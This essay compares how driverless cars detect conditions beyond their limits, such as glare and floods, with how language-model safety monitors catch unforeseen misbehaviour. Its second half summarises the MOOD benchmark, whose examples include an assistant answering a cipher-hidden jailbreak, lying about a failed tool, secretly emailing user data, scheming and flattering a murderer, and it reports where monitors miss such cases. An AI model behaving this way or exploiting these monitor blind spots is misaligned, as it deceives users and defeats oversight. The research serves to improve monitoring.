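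A driver needs time to take over, so even an accurate warning is too late if it comes immediately before a crash. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h and its driver takes three seconds to notice a warning, understand it and start braking. The car covers 83 metres in that time and about 55 more while braking hard. To avoid hitting a stationary vehicle, the driver needs the warning at least 138 metres away, or about five seconds before impact at that speed.

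Drivers need a warning about fog or glare, even though they can see it through the windscreen, because they cannot tell from their own view how much the cameras can see. Dust that a person sees through easily may make the software lose track of the car ahead. A driver who has watched FSD cope with fog ten times also has good reason to expect it to cope again.

The driver is also a poor fallback in some conditions. A driver blinded by the same sun as the camera may need several seconds to work out where the road goes. A safer design would slow the car as soon as it issued the warning, so that a late or confused response did less damage. In its letter, NHTSA asks whether Tesla's cars do anything like this, such as braking at or before disengagement.

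### Stopping with nobody at the wheel

A driverless car has to reach a safe state, which engineers call a minimal risk condition, without a driver's help. It can stop, pull over, turn round or request advice from remote staff. A car parked beside a dry road is usually in a minimal risk condition, but one stopped in a traffic lane may not be.

*Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a Waymo that stopped in front of water spouting from manhole covers during San Francisco's storm on 18 November. Two lanes were flooded, and the car blocked one of the few that remained passable. It kept itself safer than the car in San Antonio did, because it did not drive into deep water, but it obstructed the drivers behind it and would have obstructed any ambulance that needed the road.

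Another car pulled over about ten times in an hour and a half, and its passenger reported that he could no longer reach Waymo's support staff. He guessed that too many people were calling at once. Even if he was wrong, a storm could overload remote support because it affects every car in a city at the same time.

Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 needs three minutes of remote help every ten hours on a normal day. Five staff can handle the average load. If every car needed the same help as often as that passenger's car pulled over, the company would need more than 330. A fallback that works for one car at a time can therefore fail for a fleet, even if every car detects the danger.

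A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 had a similar effect. It disabled many traffic lights, and Fortune (2025) reports that some Waymos stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other cars to swerve around them. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the power cut and the number of dark traffic lights. Both explanations can be true, since a stopped car disrupts traffic most where it is already congested. In April 2026, more than a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis also stopped in traffic in the Chinese city of Wuhan.

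A good fallback has to account for where the car would stop and how many other cars would stop with it. The car might need to drive on slowly to the next exit on a fast road, or reverse out of the only dry lane on a flooded city street. These manoeuvres require it to perceive and plan well in conditions that its alarm has just flagged as beyond the car's limits.

### Crash rates and single failures

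The flood incidents are a small part of Waymo's safety record, which is strong overall. The company's reported injury rates imply about 180 crashes with a reported injury by the end of June 2026, while human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance in the same areas. Nobody was injured in Waymo's San Antonio flood incident.

People drive into floods too. On the morning of the San Francisco storm, firefighters rescued two people stuck in their cars in floodwater. To judge Waymo fairly, we would need to compare its cars with human drivers on the same flooded roads, but there seem to be no figures for this.

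Waymo's overall crash rate does not show how often its cars fail when they meet a flooded road. Electrek (2026) reports two flood incidents in San Antonio within two weeks, which, with the one in Atlanta, makes at least three by the end of May. If one mile in 100,000 crosses a flooded road, Waymo's cars would have met about 2,700 floods and driven into about 0.1% of them. If one mile in ten million does, they would have met about 27 and driven into 11%. The overall crash rate would be the same in both cases.

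The comparison also favors Waymo if the human figures include stormy days when Waymo pauses service, because only humans are then driving some of the hardest miles. This probably explains little of the more than fivefold difference, since Waymo has paused on few days, but it would matter more in a city with frequent storms.

The Tesla figures don't give even a basic crash rate. Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles is about one for every 356,000, but many of those cars may seldom use FSD or seldom drive in fog. NHTSA has asked for the monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024, which would help, but the crash record of supervised cars would still reflect both the software and its drivers. If the system misses the glare and the driver brakes in time, the failure doesn't appear in the crash record.

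### Foreseeable conditions and the coverage claim

Glare, fog, dust and floods are weak evidence for the coverage claim, because anyone listing driving conditions would include all four. In the terms of ISO 21448, they were known hazards. NHTSA calls glare, fog and airborne dust "relatively common". KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* reports that Waymo stopped service in the city for a flash flood warning in December 2025, four months before the San Antonio flood. Waymo wrote in *What's in the forecast* (2022) that it had studied weather since its earliest days.

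The cases do count against the view that enough data will solve every problem. NHTSA has asked Tesla to justify its claim that its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes and that FSD can therefore react safely to any strange scenario, "no matter how rare". If NHTSA's allegation is correct, the system had trouble with conditions that such a fleet must encounter every day.

Failures in glare are more likely to come from missing information than from missing training examples. If the sun whitens the part of the image that contains a stopped lorry, more training cannot recover the lorry, but it can teach the car to slow down when its view is obscured. In San Antonio, the car detected the water but responded poorly.

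A defender of the coverage claim can reply that "flood" is a broad category. Engineers may have planned for puddles, closed roads and official warnings, but not for deep water on a 40 mph road or for a flood that begins before any alert. The Next Web's article argues both that nobody can write rules for every scenario and that floods are ordinary weather, not edge cases. Both can be true if the list of hazards includes every broad category but not every case within each. But the details that caused trouble here were not exotic, and a team that considered deep water on a fast road could have simulated it.

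NHTSA's request for the number of glare examples in Tesla's training data is important because the answer could help show whether the system failed for lack of examples. If the developers had few images of glare, they could collect more. If they had many and the system still failed, listing the condition and training on it was not enough. Neither answer would show that glare was impossible to anticipate.

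Both cases still support the argument for runtime detection, though for a different reason than usual. A car needs to detect when conditions exceed its abilities, even if its developers already knew about those conditions. Detecting known conditions is easier than detecting unknown ones, because Tesla can record thousands of hours of fog and low sun and measure how often its system gives a warning in time.

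## Language-model monitors and unforeseen misbehaviour

Glare and floods are obvious driving hazards. A language model accepts any text that a person or program can write, so its developers have a much longer list of hazards to consider. In text, noise is garbled or altered wording that obscures a request, and a distraction is irrelevant material, such as an old chat or a web page that a search returned by mistake. A whole conversation can also be unusual because it is in a rare language, a software tool fails halfway through, or it runs very long. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that a model's safety training can weaken in long conversations, and in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) it described later updates for recognising risk that emerges gradually.

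### Small changes in wording

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how far accuracy falls when a model must be right every time. Its 544 questions are easy for most people. In one, the model must count the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with one original and three close variants that change a name, the order of clauses or the layout but require the same skill. Eighteen models answered every question six times.

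The strictest score estimates the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 times in all. If c is the number of correct answers out of six to one question, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, then:

family score = product over the four questions of C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

A single wrong answer among a family's 24 lowers the family's score from 100% to 33%. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average family score was 85.8%. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of questions correctly and had a family score of 92.4%.

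Some drop is inevitable with 16 chances to fail. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been independent, its family score would have been about 70%. It scored higher because most of its errors were on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong.

However, close variants were almost like unrelated questions, in that a model that failed one was only slightly more likely to fail the others. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same variant. Of the 108 answers to that variant, 78 were wrong, compared with 11 of the 324 answers to the other three questions combined. A correct answer to a test question is therefore limited evidence that a model will correctly answer questions that look nearly the same.

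These error rates don't apply to everyday requests, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. In another 8%, the model solved a well-known puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of reading the detail that had changed.

### Irrelevant text

Irrelevant text can change individual answers even if average accuracy stays the same. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) placed about 21,000 characters of made-up words before exam questions. The average accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 changed by no more than 0.9 points on any of four exams. On one of them, MMLU-Pro, its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by 10 points, but gains on other questions offset the loss. For the older GPT-5.4, the fall was 26.2 points. Both falls exclude an estimate of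 the drop expected by chance in the worst-affected tenth.

The affected questions differed from model to model with almost no correlation, so developers cannot find the vulnerable ones just by reading them. The models tested used little or no step-by-step reasoning, and allowing more partly reduced the problem.

Distracting text lowers a model's scores more when it resembles the task. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2025 on 11 sets of tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8% to 70.8% with a random document added, and to 48.0% with a misleading passage written for each question. On a test of social bias, its score fell from 94% to 90% with the random document and to 60.5% with the misleading passage. Distractions can therefore affect a model's conduct as well as its accuracy.

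Robust training helped or hurt depending on the method. The small model Qwen3-4B averaged 24.6% when misleading passages were present. Training it to imitate good answers to noisy questions lowered the average to 16.7%, while reinforcement learning that also rewarded it for finding the useful information raised the average to 33.4%.

### A benchmark with seven kinds of misbehaviour left out

Many developers add a monitor, a second program that reads a conversation and can block a reply or report it to a person. A common type is the guard model, a language model trained on conversations labelled safe or unsafe. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark that tests whether guard models catch kinds of misbehaviour missing from their training.

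Existing guard models are unsuitable for this test because their vast safety training datasets may already include any failure a researcher thinks of. If someone found a new failure, developers would probably add it to the next model's training data, and the benchmark would soon be out of date. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own monitors on restricted data. The main set had 85,164 labelled conversations and left out seven known kinds of misbehaviour.

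| Kind of misbehaviour | Example from the benchmark |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | A user hides a question about sabotaging an aircraft's navigation in a simple cipher, and the assistant answers |
| Lies about tools | A music program returns an error, and the assistant says the playlist is ready |
| Hidden tool use | Asked whether 17 is prime, the assistant first emails the user's data to someone without saying so |
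| Insecure code | The assistant writes database code that an attacker could exploit |
| Scheming | The assistant privately plans to harm an angry driver, then suggests a walk on the road shoulder |
| Extreme sycophancy | The assistant praises a user who claims to have murdered 13 people |
| Controlling | The assistant urges a user to exaggerate and make a scene to get a refund |

The first four involve unusual requests or settings. The last three begin with ordinary requests, and only the replies are unusual.

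One objection is that the excluded behaviours were not truly unfamiliar, because the underlying language models had already been trained on web text about lying and hacking. Feng and colleagues reply that models learn which behaviour counts as unsafe mainly in later training. The models' low scores on several of the seven kinds of behaviour support this. The researchers also used a language model to search samples of the training data for the excluded behaviours. It flagged fewer than 1% of conversations for most kinds and 7.8% for the highest, and most of these matches were false positives.

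Every monitor gives a conversation x a score S(x). The researchers set the threshold t so that 1% of safe, ordinary conversations exceed it:

P(S(x) > t) = 0.01

About 22 of the 2,160 such conversations in the test raise a false alarm. At that threshold, a monitor that scored conversations at random would have a recall of 1%.

### Two measures of unfamiliar text

A guard model estimates whether a conversation is unsafe. Feng and colleagues added detectors that estimate whether the conversation is unlike the training data, and two of the detectors helped most.

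Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. The researchers trained a model to predict safe conversations one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token before reading it, and n is the number of tokens, the standard formula is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Suppose a normal conversation has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5. Its perplexity is 2. If flattery lowers the probability of 60 tokens to 0.1 each, perplexity rises to about 5.3. If a lie lowers the probability of only five tokens, even to 0.01 each, perplexity rises to just 2.4. This is why the detector helped with sycophancy but not with lies about tools, where most of the conversation is normal.

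The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a network's internal activations are from their normal range. Let h be the list of activations for a new conversation, μ the average list for safe training conversations, and C the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary and how they vary together. Then:

distance = √((h − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ))

The formula gives more weight to changes in activations that normally vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated activations have standard deviations of 10 and 1. A change of 10 in the first gives a distance of 1, while a change of 5 in the second gives a distance of 5.

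The detector takes its activations from the guard model, so it could share the guard's blind spots. But when the researchers used activations from the original pretrained model instead, average recall fell from 44.8% to 39.4%.

The combined score was the guard's score plus a multiple of the detector's score. The multiple was the largest that did not reduce recall on familiar misbehaviour, so choosing it did not involve the seven excluded kinds.

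### What the monitors caught

The table gives recall for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with about nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

| Misbehaviour | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lies about tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
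| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

Adding both detectors raised average recall from 38.8% to 45.7%. That average includes the familiar kinds of misbehaviour, which the guard model already caught about 91% of the time. On the seven unforeseen kinds alone, average recall rose from 31.3% to 39.2%, so the best monitor still missed about three in five of these conversations.

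The gain was also smaller at a stricter threshold. When the false positive rate was limited to 0.5% instead of 1%, the average recall improved only from 33.7% to 35.5%. A busy service might need a rate that low or lower, since false alarms can outnumber real ones when misbehaviour is rare.

Feng and colleagues emphasise that a small monitor with detectors can match a guard model 20 times its size. The small Qwen2.5 model did so, reaching 36.7% against the large one's 36.0%, but the smallest Gemma model did not. With two billion parameters and both detectors, it reached 34.8%, while the 27-billion-parameter guard model reached 40.4% without detectors.

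With both detectors, recall on lies about tools and insecure code was below the 1% that random scoring would achieve. This may be partly because, when the guard model is very confident that code is safe, its low score can cancel a high score from the detector when the two are combined. Raising an alarm whenever either score is high would avoid this, but would need stricter thresholds to keep false alarms at 1%.

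A monitor may flag misbehaviour for the wrong reason. For example, a detector that was not trained on failed tool calls may flag the error message whether the assistant lies about it or admits it. MOOD includes no conversations in which a tool fails and the assistant is honest, so it cannot be used to tell whether a detector is reacting to the lie or to the error message. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests monitors on pairs of misbehaving and harmless examples, a design that could make that distinction.

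*Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* reports better results from a different kind of monitor, a set of simple classifiers that check a model's activations for 18 signs of misaligned thinking. On unfamiliar tests of five kinds of misbehaviour, they reached an AUROC of 0.935, with few false alarms on harmless conversations. The result is hard to compare with MOOD's, because a monitor can have a high AUROC and still miss many cases of misbehaviour at a 1% false positive rate. The 18 signs were also meant to span different kinds of misbehaviour, while MOOD's training data excluded whole kinds.

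### Whether more varied training solves the problem

Commercial guard models learn from many more kinds of misbehaviour than MOOD's training data contains. If a model trained on enough kinds can learn to recognise misbehaviour in general, the low scores might only reflect MOOD's restricted data. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding some of the seven excluded kinds to the training data and measuring recall on the rest.

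A direct test of the coverage claim is to train a monitor on every kind of misbehaviour its developers have listed, then test it on a kind they did not list. Researchers had already tested image classifiers in a similar way, by leaving one type of noise out of training.

A simple before-and-after comparison would not be enough, because some of the seven kinds resemble each other. A monitor trained on hidden tool use may catch lies about tools just because both involve tools. The researchers therefore compared two arrangements for each kind of misbehaviour:

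- **Union:** six separate guard models each train on the original data plus one of the other six kinds. A conversation counts as caught if any of them flags it.
- **All-but-one:** a single guard model trains on the original data plus all six other kinds.

Both arrangements benefit when the kinds resemble each other. If the single model does clearly better, it must have learned something from training on varied examples together that the separate models did not. The table gives recall for Gemma 2 9B.

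| Misbehaviour left out of training | Original guard model | Union | All-but-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Lies about tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

Training on the varied data together helped a lot with scheming and hidden tool use, but it made little difference to most other kinds of misbehaviour and gave worse results on jailbreaks. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on varied data alone.

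The comparison is somewhat unfair to varied training. Each of the six models in the union has its own threshold, set to a 1% false positive rate, so together they could raise false alarms on nearly 6% of ordinary conversations, while the single model is held to 1%. At equal false positive rates, the union's recall would probably be lower, and all-but-one training would look better.

Varied training also worked better than the detectors overall. Average recall on the seven kinds of misbehaviour was 51.8% with all-but-one training, compared with 39.2% for the original guard model with both detectors. Much of the lead came from scheming and from the two kinds of tool misuse, which resemble each other. The detectors did better on jailbreaks, sycophancy and controlling behaviour, though not always by much. The researchers did not report results for varied training and detectors together, although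 a developer would probably want both.

Training on more kinds of misbehaviour sometimes reduced recall. A guard model built on Qwen2.5 32B caught 27.6% of lies about tools after training on hidden tool use as the only extra kind, but 7.3% after training on the other five kinds as well. Scheming was the only kind for which all-but-one training beat the union in all six models the researchers tested.

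The strong version of the coverage claim therefore fails here too, since training on other misbehaviour more than doubled recall on scheming. But developers could not have predicted that recall would improve so much on scheming and hardly at all on insecure code. Insecure code is also a problem for the detection claim, because varied training helped least with it and the detectors missed nearly all of it too.

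### Harmless conversations in Swahili

Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili to measure false alarms on unfamiliar but harmless input. They used the same thresholds as before.

| Monitor | Average recall | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
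| With both | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| With Mahalanobis distance, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

The monitor with the Mahalanobis detector flagged nearly every harmless conversation in Swahili but only 1.8% of the conversations with insecure code. This is an extreme case of the mismatch Guérin and colleagues described, where a detector flags unfamiliar input instead of errors. A service that blocked every flagged reply would have been almost useless to Swahili speakers.

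Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's training data reduced the false alarms to 7.6% and left average recall unchanged. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that developers can easily remove such false alarms once they have checked that the conversations are harmless.

The repair is easier than listing conditions in advance. Developers don't have to foresee that Swahili will cause trouble, because they can see it from the alarms, and a reviewer then needs only a few examples. A mistaken alarm about a chat message also usually does less harm than a car that stops in traffic, so developers can tolerate some mistakes and learn from them.

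But the developers are still adding conditions one by one. The experiment does not show whether 20 Swahili examples would prevent false alarms in Hausa, or in an English conversation full of legal terms. Each unfamiliar group of users might face false alarms until someone reviewed their conversations. Even after the repair, harmless Swahili conversations raised alarms more than seven times as often as ordinary ones.

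The repair may also weaken the detector, because a few distant examples can widen the range it treats as normal. Suppose 40,000 safe conversations have a standard deviation of 1 in some direction, and Swahili conversations lie 100 units from the mean in that direction. Adding 20 of them raises the variance from 1 to about 6, so their distance falls from 100 standard deviations to about 41. A harmful conversation's distance in that direction falls by the same proportion.

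MOOD cannot show whether this matters in practice, because all its Swahili conversations are safe. The unchanged recall of 44.8% was measured on the original test sets, not on misbehaviour in Swahili. The guard model's 0% false positive rate is not reassuring either, since a model that understood no Swahili could get the same result. Before relying on the repair, a developer would need to translate the harmful conversations too and check that the monitor still flagged them.
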